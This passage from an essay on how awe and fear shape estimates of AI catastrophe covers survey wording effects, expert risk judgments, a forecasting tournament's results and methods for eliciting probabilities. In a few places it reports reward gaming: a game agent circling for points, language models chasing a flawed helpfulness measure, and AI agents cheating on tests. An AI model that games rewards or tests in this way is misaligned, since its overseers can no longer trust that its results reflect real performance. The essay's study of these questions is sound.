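0.20 × 85% + 0.80 × 20% = 33%.

Readers would take that as a 33% probability when the expert believes 20%. The institute corrected its report, but at least one participant admitted misreading the question and others probably did too, so nobody can now tell which question each expert was answering.

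### What this means for awe and dread

A high P(doom) is weak evidence that someone is afraid. The public's median estimate fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million when the question asked for odds instead of a percentage, but as far as anyone knows, people were no calmer. We might have concluded that the public dreads AI if we had seen only the percentages, or that it hardly thinks about AI if we had seen only the odds.

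Comparing surveys is especially risky. If a poll of frightened people finds a median estimate of 5% and a poll of calm people finds 1%, the difference could easily come from a list of examples that appears in only one questionnaire. Repeating a poll can show whether P(doom) has risen along with public fear only if the pollsters keep the wording, scale and order of the questions the same.

A randomized experiment is much less vulnerable to wording effects, because both groups see the same question and the wording affects both in the same way. But the format still affects how easily researchers can detect an effect of fear. Suppose fear doubles everyone's estimate. If the question asks for percentages, the public's median would rise from 2% to 4%. If it asks for odds, the median would rise from 1 in 30 million to 1 in 15 million, and a researcher who compared the groups in percentage points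 would detect no effect.

Comparing ratios solves that problem but still requires many people, because estimates of tiny probabilities can differ by factors of thousands, which makes a doubling hard to detect. If the standard deviation of people's answers were a factor of 100, the experiment would need about 690 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling.

Whether wording matters more than feeling depends on how the effect is measured. The effect of wording, a move from 2% to 1 in 30 million, is enormous as a ratio but only two percentage points. Research on other subjects suggested that fear might move the average P(doom) by about nine points, so wording could have the smaller effect in points. Ratios seem better for most decisions about extinction, since a policy that is well worth its cost at 2% may be a waste of money at 1 in 30 million. Points are more informative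 for someone whose P(doom) is already near 50%, and nobody has shown that changing the format would move such a person far.

### Are people who know the subject steadier?

One of the institute's employees has argued that the public survey reached people who had never thought about extinction, and that experts would be less easily swayed by the wording. Most experts in the tournament already had considered views, the employee reasoned, and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. I think this is probably at least partly right.

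The tournament provides some evidence for it. Superforecasters answered in percentages but still put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%, or one in a million, so they clearly didn't treat 1% as the smallest number available. They also agreed with the experts about asteroids and other natural causes, which suggests that both groups can handle small probabilities when they have a record to work from.

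Participants' estimates of AI risk also changed little during months of debate, but this doesn't show that they would stay the same if the question were asked in a different format. A person can defend an estimate of 3% against every objection and still have chosen it because it sounded like a sensible low number.

Experts may also have been influenced by anchors. The tournament's background material listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of them exactly 5%. The AI experts' final median was 3%. One participant, whose own estimate was 22%, suspected that others had treated a published figure of 10% as the highest estimate a reasonable person could give and hadn't wanted to exceed it. Following earlier estimates isn't always a mistake, since they may contain real information. But if each new group of experts starts from the last group's 5%, their agreement is much weaker evidence than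 it appears.

Even if experts are less sensitive to the format than the public, it could still change their estimates a lot. If they were a thousand times less sensitive, for example, odds and examples would lower their estimates by a factor of 600 instead of 600,000, and their median would still fall from 3% to 1 in 20,000. When 80,000 Hours interviewed Karger in 2024, his team had not yet tried the second format on experts or superforecasters.

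## What experts and forecasters feel, estimate and get right

Wording may sway experts less than it sways the public, but feelings could sway them just as much. Many AI researchers have spent their careers on the technology, so they have had plenty of time to grow fond or afraid of it. Nobody appears to have measured awe, fear and P(doom) together in a group of AI experts. Some of the best evidence about experts' feelings comes from toxicologists, who judge the risks of chemicals.

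### Do toxicologists judge by feeling?

Neil, Malmfors and Slovic (1992), in *Intuitive toxicology*, found large differences between toxicologists and the public. The main one, according to a set of slides by Slovic, is that many people pay little attention to the dose when a chemical can cause something dreaded, such as cancer. They assume that a small exposure must be bad if a large one is. Toxicologists learn early in their training that a chemical's harm depends on the dose.

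But toxicologists in industry, universities and government also gave different answers from one another, and the profession was sharply divided over whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effects on people. Their employers' interests may have influenced their answers, or people with different attitudes to chemicals may have chosen different jobs.

Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1996), in *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, surveyed members of the British Toxicology Society and analyzed 312 completed questionnaires. The toxicologists generally judged chemical risks to be quite low. People who like chemicals would also rate the risks as low, so this result doesn't show that the toxicologists had put their feelings aside.

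*The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) describes a more direct test. British toxicologists quickly rated 30 chemical items, including aspirin and benzene, by how good or bad each seemed. They then judged the risk from exposure to each at less than a hundredth of the level that would begin to worry a regulator. All the risks should be very small at that dose. Yet 95 of the 97 toxicologists tended to see more risk in the chemicals they felt worse about. The median correlation between how good a chemical seemed and its judged risk was −0.50.

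Feelings may not have caused those judgments. Some toxicologists believe that certain carcinogens have no completely safe dose, so they could have had a scientific reason for rating the same chemicals as both bad and risky. Like the psychometric studies, the test does little to explain why people disagree over a single hazard such as AI. Still, it does not support the idea that training separates experts' risk judgments from their feelings.

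In the early research on dread, experts' risk ratings closely followed annual deaths, which suggested that experts judge risk by facts and the public by feeling. Rowe and Wright's *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (2001) reviewed all nine studies that had compared the two groups and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods. In the later ones, the experts also differed from the public in social and demographic traits related to risk judgments. Brauner and colleagues' comparison of AI experts with the German public has the same problem.

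Experts' accuracy can be checked only on risks of known size. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments*, compared insurance underwriters with university students on life-threatening events. Only one earlier study had made this comparison, and its 15 assorted experts came closer to the true death rates than laypeople did. In the 2002 study, both groups ranked the events roughly correctly but had trouble estimating the size of the risks. Underwriters work in a business with good records of how people die, and AI experts have no such records for catastrophes, so there is even less reason to assume their estimates are the right size.

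### What people who build AI report feeling

In October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a conference in Berkeley that he was an optimist about AI and also "deeply afraid". Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, recalls seeing shapes in his dark bedroom as a child, turning on the light, and finding only a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he says, people have turned on the light and found real creatures. He complains that the conference spent little time on how people felt: "But we all feel anxious! And excited! And worried!"

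Clark's description of AI comes close to the definition of awe as a response to something too vast to understand. He thinks developers grow AI systems more than they build them, and end up with something more complex than they could have designed. He is afraid partly because AI systems can pursue the wrong goal. In 2016 he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote about an AI agent that was supposed to win a boat race in a video game. It drove in circles collecting points instead, repeatedly setting itself on fire, and never finished. Clark sees the same problem in language models that pursue a poorly chosen measure of helpfulness. He is also afraid because AI systems have begun to write some of the code for their successors.

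Amodei also combines wonder with alarm in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects humanity to receive "almost unimaginable power" and doubts that its institutions are mature enough to use it. He takes the title from a film scene in which a scientist wants to ask aliens how they got through their technological adolescence without destroying themselves.

In these statements, at least two prominent people in AI report strong mixed feelings about it, but that isn't evidence that the feelings distort anyone's P(doom). Clark's speech gives no probability of catastrophe, and his fear may be a reasonable response to what he has seen. His awe hasn't made all his forecasts dramatic, either. Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* reports that he expects AI to bring economic growth of 3 to 5%, while some optimists expect 20 to 30%.

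Clark and Amodei also have reasons to sound awed or alarmed. Both make Anthropic's products sound powerful, and alarm can also make the company seem more responsible than its rivals. But too much alarm might scare off customers or lead to rules that hurt the company. Other companies may prefer to sound calm, and Clark says that some people are spending "tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public that AI is only a tool. Safety researchers need funders to think the danger is serious, while an academic who has called AI overhyped may not want to admit to being impressed. People with such incentives can still be sincere, so it's impossible to tell what they feel from their incentives alone.

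Experts who don't run companies are also divided over whether AI is a creature or a tool. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control. Overall, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation.

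Many AI experts are therefore unfamiliar with a central argument about the danger they are estimating. Their estimates may depend more on a general picture of AI, which feelings could help form. But someone could also become afraid because they already believe AI is uncontrollable.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, was the largest attempt to get experts to examine each other's estimates. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats, climate change or existential risk. About 500 people had applied, and research assistants decided which of them counted as experts. The organizers spent about six months defining the questions, because people had used "AI risk" to mean anything from annoyance to extinction.

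The tournament had four stages.

1. Participants made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organizers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and participants debated and revised again.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could make final changes.

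Participants wrote more than five million words explaining their forecasts. The organizers paid prizes to those whose teammates found their comments most useful, and set money aside to reward accurate short-range forecasts in 2024 and 2030. Because a payment for accuracy in 2100 would not motivate participants, the organizers also asked them to predict what other experts and superforecasters would say about distant risks.

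The table gives the final medians. For AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in those subjects.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2% | 6 |
| Nuclear war causes human extinction | 0.5% | 0.07% | 7 |
| Natural causes, such as asteroids, cause human extinction | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |
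| Anything causes human extinction | 6% | 1% | 6 |

The difference matters to people who use the forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the tournament as the best available source on the danger of biological catastrophes, but warns that the tournament's forecasts may be wrong. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Karger says many of the report's results depend on which group's forecasts it uses.

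Months of discussion did little to bring the groups' estimates together. At the start, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction caused by AI was 6%, and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, mostly because the experts' median halved. Even so, the experts' median was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times at the start. Karger warns against reading much into this change, which may be partly due to news about AI during the tournament.

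Some of the change might come from experts dropping out rather than changing their minds. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* points out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. For example, if five experts estimate 1%, 3%, 6%, 10% and 20%, and the two most worried leave, the median falls from 6% to 3%.

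### Why the two sides stayed apart

The participants may not have been representative. Another commenter notes that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, many of whom consider AI an urgent threat, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. That could have raised the experts' median relative to a random sample of AI researchers. But Karger suspects that some of the most worried experts stayed away because they were busy trying to prevent disasters. Three superforecasters declined because they thought the risks weren't real and expected the questions to be boring. If others like them stayed away, a full set of superforecasters would have given an even lower median.

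Selection can explain why the groups initially disagreed so much, but not why they still disagreed after meeting. Two people who share all their evidence and reason well should usually move closer to agreement. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, because they didn't risk embarrassment over forecasts for 2100. Participants who were most worried about AI also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

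The setting may have made persuasion harder too. Participants mostly exchanged written comments, often with strangers with anonymous usernames. One recalls waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the subject. Another suspects that strong team identities made people stubborn. In one exchange, an expert relied on the estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replied that these were just one philosopher's opinions. But poor discussion can't be the whole explanation, because in a later project people on both sides spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on AI risk and still barely changed their views.

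The estimates for natural causes suggest that the lack of a historical record matters a great deal. Asteroids have hit the Earth for billions of years, so forecasters can use the frequency of large impacts as a base rate. Experts and superforecasters agreed almost exactly on this risk, even though an asteroid that could wipe out humanity would be catastrophic, fatal and uncontrollable, all qualities associated with dread.

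AI has no such base rate, so forecasters must choose what to compare it with. Many earlier technologies caused alarm and none destroyed humanity, so comparing AI with them is much more comforting than comparing it with the arrival of a more capable species. The choice depends partly on a person's worldview, and debate about individual facts may not change it.

The groups' other forecasts also suggest that they disagreed more about how the world will respond to AI than about how capable it will become. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060. Both groups expected AI to write bestselling novels by mid-century. But the experts saw a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters saw only a 2 or 3% chance. The superforecasters had more faith in regulation and in people's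 willingness to avoid using dangerous systems.

The ratio of experts' estimates to superforecasters' was almost as large for nuclear extinction, another danger with no clear base rate, as it was for AI. If awe or dread of AI in particular had raised experts' estimates, the ratio should have been much larger for AI. But each group of experts may have dreaded its own subject, so the comparison doesn't rule out an effect of feeling.

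People's general outlook could also affect their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that tournament participants who gave high estimates of AI risk also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and biological threats. One commenter predicts that the people most worried about AI would score higher on neuroticism, a tendency toward anxiety and other unpleasant feelings. That fits the finding that fearful people are more pessimistic about many kinds of events. But the pattern could also come from a reasoned belief that civilization is fragile, or from the belief that AI will make wars and biological attacks more likely. A short personality questionnaire at the start of the tournament would have helped separate these explanations.

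### Which forecasts came true

By September 2025, the organizers knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, counting each part of a question separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI, and that the superforecasters did so by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

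| What AI systems were tested on | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Knowledge of many subjects (MMLU) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Understanding long texts (QuALITY) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025. None solved the sixth and hardest problem that year, but *Hurtling through 2026* reports that several got perfect scores in July 2026.

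These results favor the experts' view of AI progress, but how strongly depends on whether the four outcomes were independent. Dividing the experts' probability for each outcome by the superforecasters' gives ratios of about 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. If the outcomes were independent, we could multiply the ratios, and the evidence would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. But the same advances in language models helped AI on all four tests. If the tests amount to a single piece of evidence, the ratio is only between 2 and 4. Someone who began by trusting the two groups equally would now give the experts' view a probability between 70% and 98%.

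The experts' advantage disappeared on other subjects. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts expected more than the superforecasters did. In 2024, machines removed about 0.01 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air. The median forecasts were 0.32 million tons from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. The experts may therefore have done better on AI partly because experts tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, and AI did progress rapidly.

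Across all the resolved questions, experts working in their own field and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them around the third percentile of the tournament. But individual participants couldn't beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Although these rules involve no emotion, their success doesn't show that feelings caused the participants' errors. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy a lot, which suggests that many of their errors went in different directions and canceled out.

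Participants' accuracy on the resolved short-range questions had a correlation close to zero with their estimates of each long-term risk. The results therefore don't show whose estimates of existential risk to trust, which the Forecasting Research Institute had hoped to learn. With only 38 questions, luck affects each person's score and makes any real relationship harder to see. If strong feelings had damaged the worried participants' judgment in general, they might have forecast worse than the others, but there is no sign of that so far.

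### Other forecasts of AI progress

Some forecasts made after the tournament were close, and others were too low. FrontierMath is a test of very difficult mathematics on which AI models had once scored 2%. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. The median forecast was about 13 percentage points too low for simple computer tasks and 20 points too low for Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

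Older forecasts have a mixed record. *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article in Asterisk, checks what 352 AI researchers predicted in 2016 about 32 milestones and concludes that, at first look, they got the pace "just right". Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about AI, reports that progress in language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* found that forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. If awe had made these forecasters exaggerate everything about AI, they would have overestimated the benchmark scores too.

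The Forecasting Research Institute runs a newer panel, LEAP, whose experts answer questions about AI every month, according to Longterm Wiki. If members of such a panel also rated their awe and fear each month, researchers could see whether a person's forecasts change when their feelings do. Comparing each expert's answers with their own earlier ones would reduce the effect of lasting differences in knowledge or temperament between experts. News could still change feelings and forecasts at the same time, so the panel would need to include some months without major AI news.

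### Does underestimating progress rule out exaggeration from awe?

Awe could raise P(doom) by making people expect powerful AI sooner than it will arrive. Forecasters' largest errors about AI's abilities were underestimates, which is evidence against this as a general explanation for high estimates. But nobody measured how much awe the forecasters felt. The superforecasters of 2022 may have felt almost none, in which case we can learn little about the effects of awe from their errors. An awed minority could also have overestimated AI's abilities while the median forecast was too low.

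Underestimating AI may produce awe, because people who expected little have more reason to feel it than people who saw the progress coming. Clark describes himself as a natural skeptic who gave in after a decade of surprises, and recalls phoning Amodei to say, "I am worried that you continue to be right." His awe seems to have followed his forecasting errors. The forecasts for 2025 give little sign that repeated surprises have made people overcorrect and expect too much. The one large miss Epoch AI found was an underestimate.

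Even a perfect forecast of AI's abilities wouldn't settle the chance of catastrophe. If only very capable AI could cause one, then

P(catastrophe) = P(capable AI) × P(catastrophe | capable AI).

The resolved questions bear mainly on the first factor. The second factor depends on whether developers can make capable systems safe, whether governments control them, and whether people give them power over weapons or laboratories. Similarly, an engineer in 1900 might have predicted the speed of modern cars and still been badly wrong about road deaths, which also depend on seat belts, speed limits and drunk driving.

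In a survey after the tournament, the organizers asked participants a similar question. Among those who answered, the median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.225% for superforecasters and 2% for experts. When they supposed that AI able to replace human labor cheaply would arrive by 2070, the medians for extinction rose to 1% and 6%. The figures aren't perfectly comparable, because the second question didn't specify the cause of extinction. But by their own reasoning, superforecasters who now accept that such AI is coming should raise their estimates about fourfold, which would still leave them at a sixth of the experts' figure.

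The speed of progress could also affect the second factor, P(catastrophe | capable AI). If AI becomes capable in 2028 instead of 2060, researchers will have three fewer decades to learn how to control it. A forecaster who thinks they need those decades should raise this probability, while one who expects safety methods to improve along with AI may leave it unchanged.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he does, the experts will again have been more accurate about AI's abilities, but the two groups could still disagree about whether AI will kill everyone.

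## Methods for more reliable forecasts of AI catastrophe

Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction in time to learn from it, so researchers have looked for ways to remove errors before a forecaster settles on a number. Different methods address different errors, since a person may be afraid for reasons unrelated to AI, have trouble expressing a very small probability, or trust a bad argument. Groups must also combine answers that can differ a hundredfold. Researchers have tried several group methods on AI risk, but they don't appear to have tested how methods for managing feelings affect estimates of P(doom).

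### Naming the source of a feeling

Schwarz and Clore asked people about the weather to stop them from mistaking a passing mood for information. Yip and Côté (2013), in *The Emotionally Intelligent Decision Maker*, tested a similar idea on anxiety. They first measured how well people understood emotions by having them choose which of several events had probably caused someone's feeling. In the first experiment, anxiety about something unrelated made people take fewer risks, mainly if they had scored low on this test. In the second, participants decided whether to sign up for a flu clinic (Medical Xpress, 2013). When the researchers told some of them where their anxiety came from, the difference between low and high scorers disappeared.

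In an interview with the Rotman School of Management, Côté explains how to apply the finding. A person facing an important decision asks what they are feeling, and then why. If they are anxious about something unrelated, such as their child's upcoming school play, they set the anxiety aside. If the decision itself makes them anxious, they ask what they might learn from the anxiety.

The procedure might not change a forecaster's P(doom), though, because Yip and Côté measured what people chose to do and didn't ask for probabilities. In *Emotion, Decision, and Risk* (2012), fear and anger unrelated to the decision changed people's willingness to take risks but not their judgments of how much risk there was. But Wake and colleagues found a link between fear and judged likelihood across many studies. In the 2012 experiments, fear also made people more cautious about lotteries but less cautious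 when the uncertainty was about another person. The chance of an AI catastrophe depends heavily on what companies and governments do, so it's hard to say which pattern would apply.

### Reappraisal and distance

Reappraisal means changing how one thinks about something to change how it feels, as when someone watching a frightening film reminds themselves that the blood is paint. Heilman, Crişan and colleagues (2010), in *Emotion Regulation and Decision Making Under Risk and Uncertainty*, showed people frightening or disgusting films and had some of them reappraise what they saw. Those who reappraised then took more risks in a game in which each pump of a virtual balloon earns money but may burst it. They also did better in the early part of a card game in which players must learn which decks lose money.

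A person can also reappraise a threat through distancing, which means imagining it from far away or from a time when it is long past. Mayiwar and Björklund (2021), in *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All*, tested this tactic in three studies with 1,483 people. In the first two, fearful people took fewer risks than others only if they did little distancing, and took more risks if they did a lot, so the tactic may overcorrect.

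Of Mayiwar and Björklund's studies, the third most resembles estimating P(doom). Participants thought about something in their lives that was making them afraid or angry, either as if reliving it or as if watching from a distance. The researchers set out to test whether distancing changed how these emotions affected risk taking, and found that it didn't. But participants who distanced themselves gave more optimistic estimates of risk, apparently because they were less afraid. This finding came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated.

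Calmer people don't always judge a feared thing differently. *The link between emotion regulation and size estimation of spiders pictures* reports that, among women with a fear of spiders, reappraisal was unrelated to their estimates of the size of spiders in pictures. Unlike P(doom), the size of a pictured spider is in plain view, so feelings may have had less room to affect the estimates.

A lower estimate isn't necessarily more accurate. Suppose an engineer who tests AI agents reads an odd log, feels uneasy and raises her estimate from 4% to 8%. A calming exercise brings it back to 4%. If her unease came from a pattern she had learned to recognize, the exercise has led her to discard valid evidence. Côté likewise considers anxiety useful information when the decision itself causes it.

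Reappraisal can preserve that information. In *Emotion Regulation and Behavior in an Individual Decision Trading Experiment*, traders who reappraised were less aroused, but their arousal in response to trades was more strongly linked to choosing the options worth most on average, especially after a loss. Traders who suppressed their feelings showed no such benefit. But unlike traders, P(doom) forecasters don't find out quickly whether they were right.

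### Considering the opposite and learning how AI works

The psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston proposed another remedy in 1984. They asked people evaluating research on a controversial subject to consider whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. This made people less biased toward research that supported their own side, and it worked better than telling them to be fair.

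A forecaster with a P(doom) of 40% might imagine that it is 2100 and AI has caused no catastrophe, then write down why. A forecaster at 0.1% would imagine that a catastrophe has happened and explain it. The exercise counters one-sided thinking, whether it comes from awe, fear or loyalty. But imagining a disaster in detail may also make it feel more likely, so every forecaster should probably write both stories, in random order.

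Teaching people how AI works might reduce awe and fear, since Tully and colleagues found less of both among people who knew more about it. But they didn't assign people to learn about AI, so the knowledge may not have caused the difference. Lessons would also give people evidence about the risk. Someone might become less amazed by a chatbot after learning how it predicts words, but raise their P(doom) after learning how often AI agents cheat on tests. A researcher who judged the lessons by whether they lowered P(doom) would call them a failure, even if they had reduced fear.

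Two forecasters interviewed in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* suggest simpler protections against dramatic news. Chris Adams avoids relying on news reports because they invite gut reactions. Joseph Matveyenko makes large changes only partway at first. If news seems to justify raising a forecast from 20% to 80%, he might start by going a third of the way, to 40%. This limits the damage from a false alarm, but a forecaster who always does it will be too slow when the news does justify 80%.

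### Expressing very small probabilities

Even calm forecasters can give very different answers depending on how the question is asked, as the public did when asked for odds instead of percentages. The most familiar remedy is to give people known risks for comparison, such as death by lightning, but they may anchor on these examples as well as learn from them.

A logarithmic scale gives each tenfold change the same amount of space. On an ordinary 20-centimeter line from 0% to 100%, a 2% chance is four millimeters from the 0% end, and a 1 in 30 million chance is less than a hundred-thousandth of a millimeter from it. On a logarithmic line of the same length from 1 in a billion to certainty, the 2% chance is about 16 centimeters from the bottom and the 1 in 30 million chance is about 3.4 centimeters from it, so a person can mark either without worrying about decimals.

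The logarithmic line introduces its own bias. Someone who has no idea and marks the middle would be giving a probability of 50% on the ordinary line but about 1 in 32,000 on the logarithmic one. Van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues (1999) described a related problem in *How to Elicit Many Probabilities*. When they asked two cancer specialists to mark several probabilities on one line, the specialists tended to space their marks in a visually pleasing way.

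Other standard methods also failed with rare cases. The specialists found it hard to imagine a hundred patients with an unusual combination of symptoms, and they considered betting on patients' outcomes bizarre or unethical. Asking AI researchers to imagine a hundred future worlds, or to bet on human extinction, would probably work no better.

Van der Gaag and colleagues eventually described each case in plain words beside a vertical scale marked with both numbers and phrases. The cancer specialists liked this method and gave 150 to 200 probabilities an hour, but that doesn't make their answers accurate. They also didn't always read the phrases as the researchers intended. In earlier tests, people had understood "improbable" as about 15%. The specialists took it to mean 5% or less, because cancer doctors rarely tell a patient that something is impossible and say "improbable" instead.

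Researchers could also ask each respondent for both a percentage and odds, point out any gap, and ask which answer they would defend. Someone who said 2% and then 1 in 30 million would learn that the answers differ by a factor of 600,000. They might choose one or admit that they have no stable estimate, which would be useful to know before averaging their answer with others.

There is some evidence that asking people for values rather than probabilities makes their forecasts of quantities more reliable. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues had 1,147 people forecast quantities such as exchange rates. In one format, people divided 100% among several ranges. In the other, they named the values they thought the outcome had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below. Accuracy in the first survey predicted accuracy in the last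 much better when people named values (a correlation of 0.58 versus 0.26), though some gave impossible answers, such as a 75% value below their 50% value.

This format would need to change for forecasts of AI catastrophe. Someone who sees a 2% chance of extinction could give five sensible values for how many people AI will kill by 2100 without revealing that belief, because extinction would lie above the 95% value. The researcher would also have to ask for the 99% and 99.9% values, which people may find as hard to judge as the original probability.

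### Allowing for a flawed argument

A forecaster who expresses a tiny probability perfectly may still have reached it by a bad argument. The formula from Ord and colleagues corrects for this. It takes the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound and the chance if it is flawed, multiplies each by the probability of that case, and adds the results. Suppose an argument puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million. A reader is 99% sure that it's sound, and thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1% if it isn't. Then

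P(catastrophe) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001.

The reader should put the probability at about 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times the argument's figure. Nearly all of that probability comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

Is 99% too little trust? Ord and colleagues estimate it by splitting an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations:

P(argument sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, if the theory is) × P(calculations correct).

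To show how often calculations go wrong, they cite hospitals, where staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2% of the time even though lives depend on it. They think it is reasonable to guess that risk analysts make one mistake per thousand simple calculations. Theories and models of AI are much less settled than arithmetic. A reader who is 95% confident in the theory, 90% in the model and 99% in the calculations can be only about 85% confident in the whole argument. If the risk is still 1% when the argument fails, the overall estimate rises to about 1 in 650.

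A second argument helps if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If two independent arguments each support a risk estimate of one in a million, and each has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 1 in 10,000, and the overall estimate falls to about two in a million. But if both arguments assume companies will notice a dangerous system in time, both may fail if that assumption is wrong.

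The correction can also lower an estimate. Suppose someone's argument implies a 90% chance of catastrophe, but they think the argument is only 60% likely to be sound and would estimate 5% without it. They should then estimate 56%. The correction makes little difference in the middle of the range. Applied as in the first example, it changes an estimate of 5% to 4.96%.

The weak point is the estimated chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. By definition no argument supports that estimate, so a forecaster may fall back on how dangerous AI feels. If fear raises it from 1% to 10%, the overall risk in the first example rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Forecasters should report this estimate separately so that others can see how much it affects the final one.

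### Breaking the forecast into parts

Forecasters often break a hard question into easier ones. Matveyenko became interested in forecasting through puzzles like estimating how many piano tuners a city needs from the demand for tuning and each tuner's workload. For AI catastrophe, the easier questions might be whether someone builds a dangerous system, whether it escapes control, and whether people can stop it.

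The best evidence on how this works for AI comes from practitioners. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts, mostly about attacks in which people misuse AI. The researchers warn that most current models treat the parts as independent, which is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious code will probably also be good at hiding it.

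Ignoring how the steps to a catastrophe are connected can cause a large error. Suppose a catastrophe requires five steps, each with a 50% chance. If the steps are independent, the chance of all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If they all depend on one thing, such as how capable AI becomes, they may happen together or not at all, in which case the chance is 50%. Estimating the connections is a lot of work, because five steps have ten pairs and ten steps have forty-five.

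Unlike pessimism, missing scenarios make risk estimates too low. A model that adds up only the routes to disaster its builders thought of omits the rest, so the workshop participants suggested treating the estimates from many such models as lower limits. They also doubted that adding detail is worthwhile when the data are poor, since a detailed model can look accurate while depending on guesses. Such a model may provide an order-of-magnitude estimate at best.

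Decomposing a forecast won't remove the influence of feelings if they affect every part. Small distortions compound when the estimates are multiplied. If fear raises each of five estimates from 50% to 60%, their product rises from 3% to almost 8%. A forecaster can check for this by also estimating the overall probability directly and investigating any large gap between the two results.

### Delphi and IDEA

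Groups can catch mistakes that a person would miss alone, but people may also defer to whoever is most senior or most alarmed. The Delphi method, which dates from the early Cold War, limits this deference. According to *Scalable Delphi* (2026), its principles are repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. Experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, then revise their own answers.

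The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a discussion among experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how a team applied it to AI. Each expert studies the same risk model, estimates every number in it and writes down the reasons. The team then directs discussion to the numbers on which experts disagree most. Afterwards, each expert estimates again, and the team combines these second estimates. To reduce overconfidence, experts first give the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess, and finally how sure they are that the true value lies within the range.

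In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on Delphi and found that Delphi groups usually did better than the average of people who answered separately. Most of those experiments used questions whose answers researchers could soon check. Delphi is common in forecasting AI, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a review of 13 such studies from 2014 to 2024. Those studies covered subjects like health care, manufacturing and AI's general progress, where a mistake does much less harm than one about extinction.

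Anonymity keeps panelists from being swayed by each other's status, but it doesn't keep recent news from swaying them all. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that an expert may give too much weight to a recent, prominent failure or a much-discussed theoretical danger. If a panel had met just after the Hugging Face break-in, the same messages might have shaken everyone, and each member would then have taken the others' worry as confirmation.

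### Rewarding accuracy when nobody knows the answer

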